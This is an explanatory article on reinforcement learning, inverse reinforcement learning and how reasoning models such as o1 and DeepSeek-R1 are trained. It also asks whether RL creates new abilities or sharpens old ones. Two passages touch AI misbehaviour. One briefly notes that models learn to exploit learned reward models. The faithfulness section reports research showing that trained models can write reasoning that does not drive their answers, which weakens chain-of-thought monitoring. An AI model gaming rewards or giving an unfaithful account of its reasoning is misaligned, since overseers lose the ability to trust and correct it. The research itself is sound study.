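# Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning as routes to goal-directed superintelligent systems

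## What are reinforcement learning, inverse reinforcement learning and goal-directed systems?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a machine learning method in which a system acts and receives a numerical score for the result. An algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with observed behaviour, usually a person's, and searches for the scoring rule that would explain it.

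Reinforcement learning (RL) and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) both belong to the mathematics of sequential decisions, and for a long time their natural uses were games and robots. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) lists among RL's successes superhuman play at video games, mastery of chess and Go, robots that manipulate objects and, more recently, language models that reason about mathematics. RL now figures in arguments about far more powerful machines because of its success with language models. IRL figures in the same arguments because a powerful machine needs a goal, and human behavior provides plenty of evidence of what people want.

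### From reward to behaviour

An RL problem has an agent and an environment. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The reward function assigns this number to each state or action. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action. For each state, it may specify one action or give each action a probability. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network.

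The simplest version of the problem, a Markov decision process, assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that the state holds everything about the past that matters for the future. In many real tasks, the agent sees only part of the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. Several places could have the same view of a door, so the agent has to keep a running estimate of where it is.

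A single reward rarely settles whether an action was a good one, since actions can pay off much later. What the agent has to maximise is the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In the overview's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, and the agent does slightly better by reaching it sooner. If γ is 0, the agent considers only the next reward. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. γ can also represent the chance that the interaction continues after each step, so a γ of 0.9 suits an agent that faces a one-in-ten chance of the interaction ending at every step.

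The value of a state is the return that an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy. It is an expectation because the policy and the environment may both involve chance. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value from the starting state. The forward problem is to find that policy given a reward function. This is useful because it is often easier to specify a reward that captures the point of a task than to write out the steps (Gleave and Toyer, 2022). If the environment is small and fully known, a computer can work out the best policy directly. Usually the environment is neither small nor fully known, so the agent has to learn by trial and error.

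### A walker at a gate

For example, suppose a walker at a garden gate can get home in one step by cutting across a flower bed, or in three by taking the path. Arriving home gives a reward of 10. Trampling the flowers subtracts c from the reward, where the value of c is left open for now. The discount factor is 0.9.

If she crosses, she collects 10 − c at once. If she goes round, she collects nothing on the first two steps and 10 on the third, so her return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Going round is better exactly when 8.1 > 10 − c, or c > 1.9. A walker with c = 1 should cross, for a return of 9. A walker with c = 3 would get only 7 by crossing and should go round.

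Working backwards, as algorithms for larger problems do, gives the same answer. The return from any state is the reward now plus γ times the return from the next state, so the last corner before home is worth 10, the corner before it 9, and the choice of the path at the gate 8.1. Conventions differ on when discounting starts. The overview's illustration discounts by one more step, which would make the two returns 9 − 0.9c and 7.29. Both are a tenth smaller, so the threshold stays at 1.9.

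The discount factor γ matters here as much as the flowers do. In general, the walker should go round them when c exceeds 10(1 − γ²). If γ is 0.99, a c of 0.2 is enough, but if γ is 0.5, c must exceed 7.5.

Now suppose that she knows neither the garden nor the penalty c, and has to learn. She starts by crossing the flower bed on half of her walks. With c = 3, her value at the gate is 7.55, halfway between the return of 7 for crossing and 8.1 for taking the path. Each walk gives her a sample of one of these returns, and a learning rule that shifts probability towards the action with the higher return will eventually lead her to always take the path, raising her value to 8.1. The rule responds only to the returns, so if whoever wrote the reward function had forgotten about the flower bed and left c at 0, the same rule would have taught her to trample it on every walk.

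The reward function is part of how someone states the problem. A designer chooses it as a training signal, or an observer uses it to describe an aim, but neither use makes it the trained system's goal.

Standard RL theory also assumes that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some suitable reward, which is called the reward hypothesis. Amir and colleagues cite recent theoretical work that suggests otherwise, and they define goals instead as preferences over whole distributions of experience. For example, suppose the walker in the garden wants to spread the wear evenly by crossing on exactly half of her walks. If she crosses with probability p, her value is p(10 − c) + (1 − p) × 8.1. This is linear in p, so an even split can never beat both always crossing and never crossing, whatever c is. No reward attached to the steps of a single walk makes her goal the uniquely best policy.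 The reward hypothesis is therefore an assumption rather than a theorem about goals in general, although most of the aims that matter below are not like the walker's.

### From behaviour to reward

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, introduced the problem in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Two years later, he and Andrew Ng gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They thought a machine could use it to learn a skill by watching an expert, or a scientist could use it to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is maximising.

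In the inverse problem, a neighbour watches the walker take the long way round the garden and tries to infer her rewards. He knows the layout and her discount factor of 0.9, and he assumes that she chooses optimally. He can conclude that her penalty for trampling is greater than 1.9, but not how much greater. Algorithms for the inverse problem differ largely in the criteria they add to choose among the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour.

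Inferring her reward is more useful to him than copying her route, because the route may not suit another garden. Suppose the true value of c is 3. If the path took four steps, she would still go round, for a return of 7.29 against 7 for crossing. If it took five, she would cross, because going round would return only 6.56. He couldn't learn this from a record of her footsteps in the first garden, but her reward function, together with a solution to the forward problem, gives the right route in every garden.

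### Language models and base models

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Developers train it on an enormous body of text. An algorithm compares the network's predictions with the actual next token and adjusts the network to make that token more likely. To write, the model draws a token from its own probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A model with only this training is called a base model. It is good at continuing documents, but if given an exam question, it may well write more questions instead of an answer. Developers apply RL after this training. In RL terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the network. The reward can come at the end, when a person or a program checks the result.

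### Superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that is far better than humans at practically every kind of cognitive work. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, set a higher bar in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) because they compare the machine with organisations of people. In virtually every domain, their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would finish perhaps ten times sooner. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays Go, don't qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. A system that matched human experts in every field would also fall short, although no human can do that.

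A formal measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the report's co-authors, underlies their informal bar. It is defined in RL terms as an agent's average performance across all computable environments with all computable reward functions, with simpler ones given more weight. Genewein and colleagues treat it as a guide to what "general" means, not as a test that anyone could run. Because the average covers every reward function, a high score means that the agent could do well at almost any aim, but it does not indicate which aim the agent will have.

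### Goal-directed systems

A system is goal-directed if one can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it chooses actions for their effect on some outcome. The idea comes from Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind. One can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by taking what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and asking what such an agent would do. For people and good chess programs, only the intentional stance is practical.

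The stance is useful for predicting behaviour when circumstances change. If something blocks the garden path, the walker will look for another way home, while a toy train on a track round the same flower bed will stop at the obstacle. Assuming a wish to get home therefore predicts what the walker does, but not what the train does. This definition does not require consciousness, and goal-directedness comes in degrees, which researchers have tried to measure.

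A system can be highly capable with little goal-directedness. It is useful to think of AlphaGo as trying to win, at least within the game of Go. But thinking of AlphaFold as trying to bring something about adds nothing to the plain description that it maps protein sequences to shapes. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) distinguish automation from autonomy in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, and their example of automation is a welding robot. The welding robot is extremely precise and corrects small errors as it goes, but much of its reliability comes from engineers having arranged the factory around it and prepared responses to the variations they foresaw. Autonomous robots have to work out new courses of action for themselves.

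The intentional stance is harder to apply to base models. If a base model is given the opening moves of a game between two beginners, its training favours continuing with beginners' moves, even if it could play well, because such a document would most likely contain them. Assuming that the model wants to win therefore predicts its moves badly. The same model can also write a character who wants to win, and the intentional stance then works on the character. Whether RL gives a base model goals across all its work is an empirical question that can't be answered from the model's capability alone.

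### The two-part proposal

Developers could combine the two methods. They would use RL to make a system superintelligent, by extending the kind of training that produced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out a long line of thought before they answer. They would use IRL to infer a reward function from what people do, and the system would then pursue it. The advantage of IRL is that nobody has to write human values down. Many tasks have a subjective element, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* observes that for these a machine needs a way to learn about people as well as about the world.

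The second half is much older than o1. Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as the main evidence. Bostrom had already discussed "value learning" in 2014, meaning that a machine is given a criterion that picks out the right values and uses its own intelligence to discover what they are. He presented this approach as promising but with serious problems still to solve.

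In the garden example, the first half of the proposal is a machine that can find the best route through any garden for any c, and the second half is the number c. Either half can fail while the other succeeds. Suppose the gardeners put the damage at 3 and the machine infers 1.5. It will cross the bed every time and calculate its return as 8.5. By the gardeners' figure, the return is 7, when it could have been 8.1, and better route-finding would not help. A correct c would not help either if training had produced a machine that pursues something else.

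## How is a reasoning model such as o1 trained?

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers. Little else about the method is public. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024), describes the algorithm only as large-scale and highly data-efficient, and does not specify the reward, the training problems or the base model. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try something else when an approach wasn't working.

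The effect on test scores was large. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, o1 answered 74% of the questions correctly with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a long chain of thought, answered 12% correctly. Outsiders could not study how o1 reached its answers, because OpenAI hides the raw chains of thought and shows users a summary written by the model. OpenAI said it did this partly for competitive advantage and partly to keep the option of monitoring the chains.

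The details therefore come from developers who published how they trained their own reasoning models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described its models in the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025, later revised). One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, came close to o1's AIME score after a simple form of RL. This shows that a simple method can be enough, but not whether OpenAI used the same one.

### One training step

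The step starts with a question that has a checkable answer, such as "What is the sum of all multiples of 7 below 100?" The model writes several complete attempts, or rollouts, which differ because it draws its tokens at random. Suppose it writes eight, and two end in the correct answer, 735. One of the six wrong rollouts leaves out 98 and ends in 637.

A program compares each final answer with the stored one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, regardless of the working. This is called a verifiable reward.

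The algorithm then needs to know whether each rollout was better or worse than usual for this model on this question. For the walker who crossed the flower bed on half of her walks, taking the path was 0.55 better than her average and crossing was 0.55 worse. This difference is the advantage. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), uses the average reward of the group as its standard of comparison and divides by the group's standard deviation:

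Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and G is the number of rollouts in the group. If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the network to make the tokens of the correct rollouts more likely and the tokens of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. This kind of rule is a policy gradient. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the direction of the adjustment is

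Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(token t of rollout i | the question and the tokens before t)

where π is the network's probability and ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the network's weights would raise the quantity after it fastest.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Suppose that in one of the two correct rollouts, the model first arrived at 637, then checked whether it had missed a multiple, found 98 and corrected its answer. The update makes everything in that rollout more likely, including both the mistake and the check. But over thousands of questions, mistakes appear more often in wrong rollouts and useful checks more often in correct ones, so rewarding only the final answer can teach a model to check its work, although this takes many rollouts.

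If all eight rollouts are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, so every advantage is exactly zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

If a share p of the rollouts is correct, each correct one gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). A single correct rollout in a group of 16 gets +3.87, so the model learns a great deal from a rare success, if one occurs. If the model solves a question once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 has only about a 15% chance of including a success, and if it never solves the question, more rollouts don't help.

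### The full objective

A policy gradient can change the network too much at once. GRPO limits the change by maximising the following quantity:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β D_KL ) ]

with

ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q)

D_KL = π_ref(oᵢ | q)/π_θ(oᵢ | q) − log( π_ref(oᵢ | q)/π_θ(oᵢ | q) ) − 1

The symbols have these meanings:

- q is a question, oᵢ is the i-th of the G rollouts for it, and E is the average over questions and rollouts.
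- θ stands for the weights of the network in training, and π_θ(oᵢ | q) is the probability that this network gives to rollout oᵢ. π_old is the copy of the network that wrote the rollouts.
- ρᵢ shows how much the probability of a rollout has changed since the model wrote it. It is 1 at first, and 1.1 once the rollout has become 10% more likely.
- Aᵢ is the advantage.
- ε sets how far ρᵢ can usefully move. The clip function returns ρᵢ if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise the nearer of those two limits.
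- π_ref is a reference copy of the network, D_KL estimates how far the trained network has moved from it, and β is the weight of this penalty.

With ε = 0.2, the term for a correct rollout in the example grows from 1.73 to 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08 as training makes the rollout more likely. It then stays there, so raising the probability further adds nothing to the sum. For a wrong rollout, the term stops increasing once the rollout's probability has fallen by a fifth. When a probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum in the formula is the unclipped value. If a correct rollout has become half as likely, for example, the update can still raise its probability.

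All this would be unnecessary if the model generated new rollouts before every update, because ρᵢ would then always start at 1, but that would be slow. According to the later revision of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's system generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, with one update per batch. By the last batch, the network had been updated 15 times since it generated the rollouts.

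DeepSeek set the limit very loosely. For the first RL stage of R1, the successor to R1-Zero, ε was 10, so a rollout could become up to 11 times as likely before clipping took effect. The lower limit was −9, and a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so clipping never applied to wrong answers. DeepSeek reports that a lower ε cuts off the learning signal for many tokens and hurts performance, while a higher one can make training unstable.

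The penalty was also loose. β was 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest network, so the penalty slowed the network's drift but did not keep it close to the base model. Khatri and colleagues leave the penalty out of their baseline algorithm, as others have in large training runs. They also compared dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, dividing it by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all. All three performed about equally well, so the comparison with the group's average seems to be the part of the formula that matters most.

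That comparison also separates GRPO from PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the older algorithm from which it takes its clipping. PPO gets its standard of comparison from a second network, usually about as large as the first, which predicts the final reward from a partial answer. The reward is hard to predict partway through a long chain of thought, because the model may later contradict what it has written so far. In DeepSeek's test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well. The main advantage of GRPO seems to be that it needs fewer computing resources.

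### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and applied RL without first training it on worked examples. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers. It gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers.

For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with the reference answer, and for programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is difficult to determine. It also did not use a trained reward model for reasoning tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit such rewards in large-scale training.

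Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each. Over 10,400 steps, this comes to about 5.3 million rollouts.

The January preprint reports that accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with one attempt per question. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in Nature that September, gives the same starting point but a final score of 77.9%. The revised preprint describes a jump in accuracy at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum rollout length to 65,536 tokens, which may explain the difference. Both versions report 86.7% when the model's most common answer to each question was counted, although the preprint used 64 answers per question and the later version used 16.

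The preprint also compares R1-Zero with the o1 model of September 2024:

| Test | o1 (September 2024) | R1-Zero (preprint) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 77.3% | 73.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.4% | 50.0% |
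| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1,843 | 1,444 |

The two were close in mathematics, but R1-Zero was clearly behind in programming.

During training, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. The word "wait" suddenly became more common as the model went back over its steps. DeepSeek's researchers attribute the growth solely to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". That is a little too strong, because length also jumped when they raised the length limit. But the earlier growth must have come from the reward for correct answers, since longer attempts that included a check or a second approach were presumably correct more often.

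Khatri and colleagues put the whole run at 100,000 hours on H800 chips, or 3.75% of the compute for pre-training, the stage that produces the base model. Pre-training would then have taken about 2.7 million hours.

R1-Zero's ability to reason came from its base model's pretraining as well as from the reward. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the base model had already seen a large amount of mathematics and code, including text that works through problems step by step. They also found many answers by OpenAI's models among the web pages in its training data, which they say they did not include deliberately. By their account, this exposure allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, and RL could then pick out the good ones.

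R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of readable examples and then applied RL, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek used the resulting model to help produce about 600,000 examples of reasoning, added 200,000 examples of other kinds, and used them all for another round of ordinary training. A second RL stage also used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero, but its Codeforces rating was 2,029. Most commercial reasoning models are probably trained more like R1 than R1-Zero, since users want readable answers on many subjects.

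### Tools, longer tasks and more RL

R1 could not use a calculator or a search engine. Guo and colleagues expected this to change quickly, because it isn't hard to build a training environment with tools. Developers have since trained models to use them. A tool gives the model new actions. The model writes a command, a separate program runs it, and the result is added to the text before the model continues. The reward can still come at the end, for example from checking whether a repaired program passes its tests. The formulas stay the same, except that the update should skip the tool's tokens, since the model did not choose them.

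This method is harder to use on long tasks. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering for R1 because evaluating each attempt took too long, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek's earlier model. A single reward also covers far more decisions in a long task. If a model works for an hour and gets a 0, the reward doesn't show which step went wrong.

Training has become more efficient partly through better engineering. Khatri and colleagues use one set of chips to generate rollouts and another to update the network. In the most efficient arrangement they found, the first set generates rollouts continuously, and a model may receive new weights partway through a rollout and continue from there. This arrangement needed less compute than the usual one to reach about the same final performance.

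Developers have also greatly increased the compute used for RL. Khatri and colleagues report that it rose more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. Ten times the RL compute of R1-Zero would have equalled 37.5% of its pre-training compute. At that scale, RL is a substantial part of training, and a mistake in the reward can have a much greater effect on what the model does.

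### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Training rewards a correct answer whether the model reached it through the steps it wrote or settled on it beforehand. This matters for OpenAI's plan to monitor o1's chain of thought, which assumes, in the announcement's words, that the chain is "faithful and legible". The style of the reasoning is a poor guide to whether it is faithful. DeepSeek gave R1 a first-person style of reasoning because users find it more engaging, and its researchers warn that this may lead people to trust the model more than they should.

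In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with verifiable rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle and took two measurements both before and after training.

To measure causal importance, they cut off the reasoning after each token and forced the model to answer immediately. They compared the probability of its final answer at each cut with the probability after the full reasoning, and averaged the differences. If the model already gives 735 a probability of 90% before it has added anything up, and still gives it 90% at the end, the score is close to zero because the addition had little effect on the answer.

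To measure sufficiency, they removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. If that model reached the same answer both times, the reasoning was complete enough to follow without the question.

Training improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which means that the model's answer was more or less fixed before it started to reason. Yu and colleagues confirmed this by training the model to answer immediately. On the tasks where both scores had ended low, it did about as well without reasoning, and slightly better on average. On the others, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. The reward for correct answers therefore allowed the model to produce reasoning that it used on only some tasks.

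The problem looks fixable, at least at this scale. On eight of the worst tasks, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on 64 examples of clear reasoning from a stronger model. After RL, causal importance was about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples, and accuracy was also higher. Adding either measurement to the reward also worked, with no loss of accuracy. The gains in sufficiency remained under a stricter version of the test designed to catch a model that copies the question into its reasoning.

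It is less clear how far the finding applies to models like o1. The models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and many of the puzzles were evidently easy enough to solve without written steps. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME, which suggests that it relies on its reasoning there, but Yu and colleagues did not test a model that large.

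## Does this training create new abilities or sharpen old ones?

GRPO and similar algorithms learn only from answers that the model itself generates. RL may therefore only make a model give its best existing answers more often. If so, RL won't help with a problem that the base model would not solve in any practical number of attempts. A developer who wanted a superintelligent system would then have to get the missing abilities from somewhere else, such as a better base model. But if RL can build abilities that the base model lacks, more RL might be enough.

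### Counting the problems a model can solve

Researchers study this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. With k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. With k in the hundreds, it also counts problems that the model solves only rarely. If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

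and the score on a test is the average over its problems.

For example, suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After RL, the rates are 95% and 0%.

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 15.5% | 47.5% |
| pass@8 | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| pass@256 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

RL has tripled the model's accuracy, but the model can no longer solve B at all. The base model does better when both models get eight or more attempts.

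In practice nobody knows p, so researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how many of the possible groups of k attempts would include a success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If one of ten attempts succeeds, half of all groups of five include that success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. When k equals n, a single success counts the problem as solved, so scores at the largest k can depend on luck.

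Given an enormous number of attempts, even random tokens would produce a correct solution. Any claim about what a base model can't do therefore holds only for a given number of attempts.

### Evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of the mathematics tests, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead when allowed 128 attempts.

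They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

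Accuracy kept rising while the range of solvable problems slowly shrank. The pattern was less regular on MATH-500, an easier test, where pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% before falling to 95.4%.

A model given a thousand attempts could guess some AIME answers, which are whole numbers below 1,000, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for five of the six questions they could judge, and the RL-trained model for four of six. These are small numbers, but the programming results showed the same trend, and it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of program tests by guessing.

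Training on another model's solutions had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every k. So pass@k can detect when training widens a model's range of abilities.

Yue and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from the huge number of possible texts. In Go, RL can start from random play and keep discovering strategies. A language model that started from random tokens would almost never earn a reward, so training relies on the base model's existing tendencies to find correct answers. Most text that departs from those tendencies is nonsense and earns no reward, and if every rollout on a question fails, that question doesn't change the model.

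However, the experiments were fairly small. 450 steps of 128 questions, with 8 rollouts per question, come to about 460,000 rollouts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's 5.3 million. Increasing the rollouts per question from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with much more RL would eventually overtake the base model.

### Evidence for new abilities

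Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that RL can create new abilities. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they claim that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve problems it could not solve before, even with extensive sampling. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the gains came on tasks where the base model was weak, particularly puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions. That paper also tested RL on synthetic programming problems that required unfamiliar strategies, and training in stages brought a model to a 100% pass rate on one family of them.

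RL can also make a long task possible by making each step more reliable. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If RL raises the rate for each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or 16.8%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea on four unusual algebraic systems, one of them built from the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations only and tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chains a model had failed in all 128 attempts before RL, 22.6% became solvable, meaning the model now succeeded at least one time in eight. Its average success rate on these newly solvable chains was about 60%. The Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some single operations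 they had already mastered.

Whether these abilities count as new depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. A model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem has about a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used for AIME. By their standard, it could probably solve the problem before the training. That standard hardly matters for longer tasks. In a 20-step task, raising the success rate of each step from 30% to 95% raises the chance of completing the whole task from about 1 in 29 billion to 36%. Nobody could sample a base model 29 billion times for every problem, so making each step more reliable can give a model an ability it lacked in practice.

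It is less clear whether RL can teach a model to combine skills in the first place. Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can if the model already has the separate skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, a model that could do each part of a problem separately also needed training on worked examples of two-part problems. With those examples, RL extended the skill to problems with three to five parts, but without them it brought no improvement. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had mastered two mathematical skills through RL almost always failed when a problem needed both.

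Training directly on combined problems works better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on three-part problems when its RL training included two-part problems, and 40.3% when it didn't. Training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026). In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, their models could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with unfamiliar structures, though some structures remained difficult. RL seems able to extend a model's existing ability to combine skills, but the evidence that it can create that ability is weaker.

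A developer can also give the model a little help with problems it never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled each model up to 256 times per problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They then trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, applied GRPO, and repeated the process twice. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions may account for much of the gain, since Yue and colleagues had found that a teacher can widen the range of problems a model can solve.

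In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) used no teacher and changed the update rule to favour network weights for which small changes reduce the reward only slightly. They report higher pass@256 in mathematics at about the same single-attempt accuracy, which suggests that some of the narrowing comes from the usual algorithms rather than from RL itself.

### Strategy selection

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both effects in the same trained model. They applied GRPO to Qwen3-14B-Base and to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already learned to follow instructions. Both trained on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 rollouts for each, or about 1.6 million rollouts. The researchers then sampled 1,024 answers to each test question. These are some of the results before and after RL:

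| Model and test | pass@1 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| Qwen, BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

The AIME changes at 1,024 attempts mean little, because each exam has only 30 questions. Qwen's score fell on the 2024 exam because of two questions that the trained model never answered correctly. The base model had answered one of them correctly three times and the other once. The BoxNet result is more reliable. The trained Qwen did better than its base model at every number of attempts, and its pass@1024 rose to 67.0% when Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the training.

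Adding programming problems could also make the model worse. On one problem from CodeContests, a programming test, the base model succeeded in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but after the mixed training it succeeded in none, because every program it wrote was too slow. On another problem, successes rose from 0 to 74, and both changes are too large to be due to chance.

Cheng and colleagues then examined how the models reached their answers. For each of 240 questions, they sampled 16 answers from Qwen's base model and 16 from the version trained on mathematics. Another language model sorted the answers by their main method, counting an exhaustive search and an algebraic shortcut as different methods. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the trained model. Yet 487 of the trained model's 3,840 answers, or 12.7%, used a method that did not appear among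 the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming task, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster binary search.

These routes may not have been new to the model. If a base model uses a route in 5% of its answers, there is a 44% chance that a batch of 16 answers won't include it. A second batch of 16 from the same base model would also contain some routes that were missing from the first.

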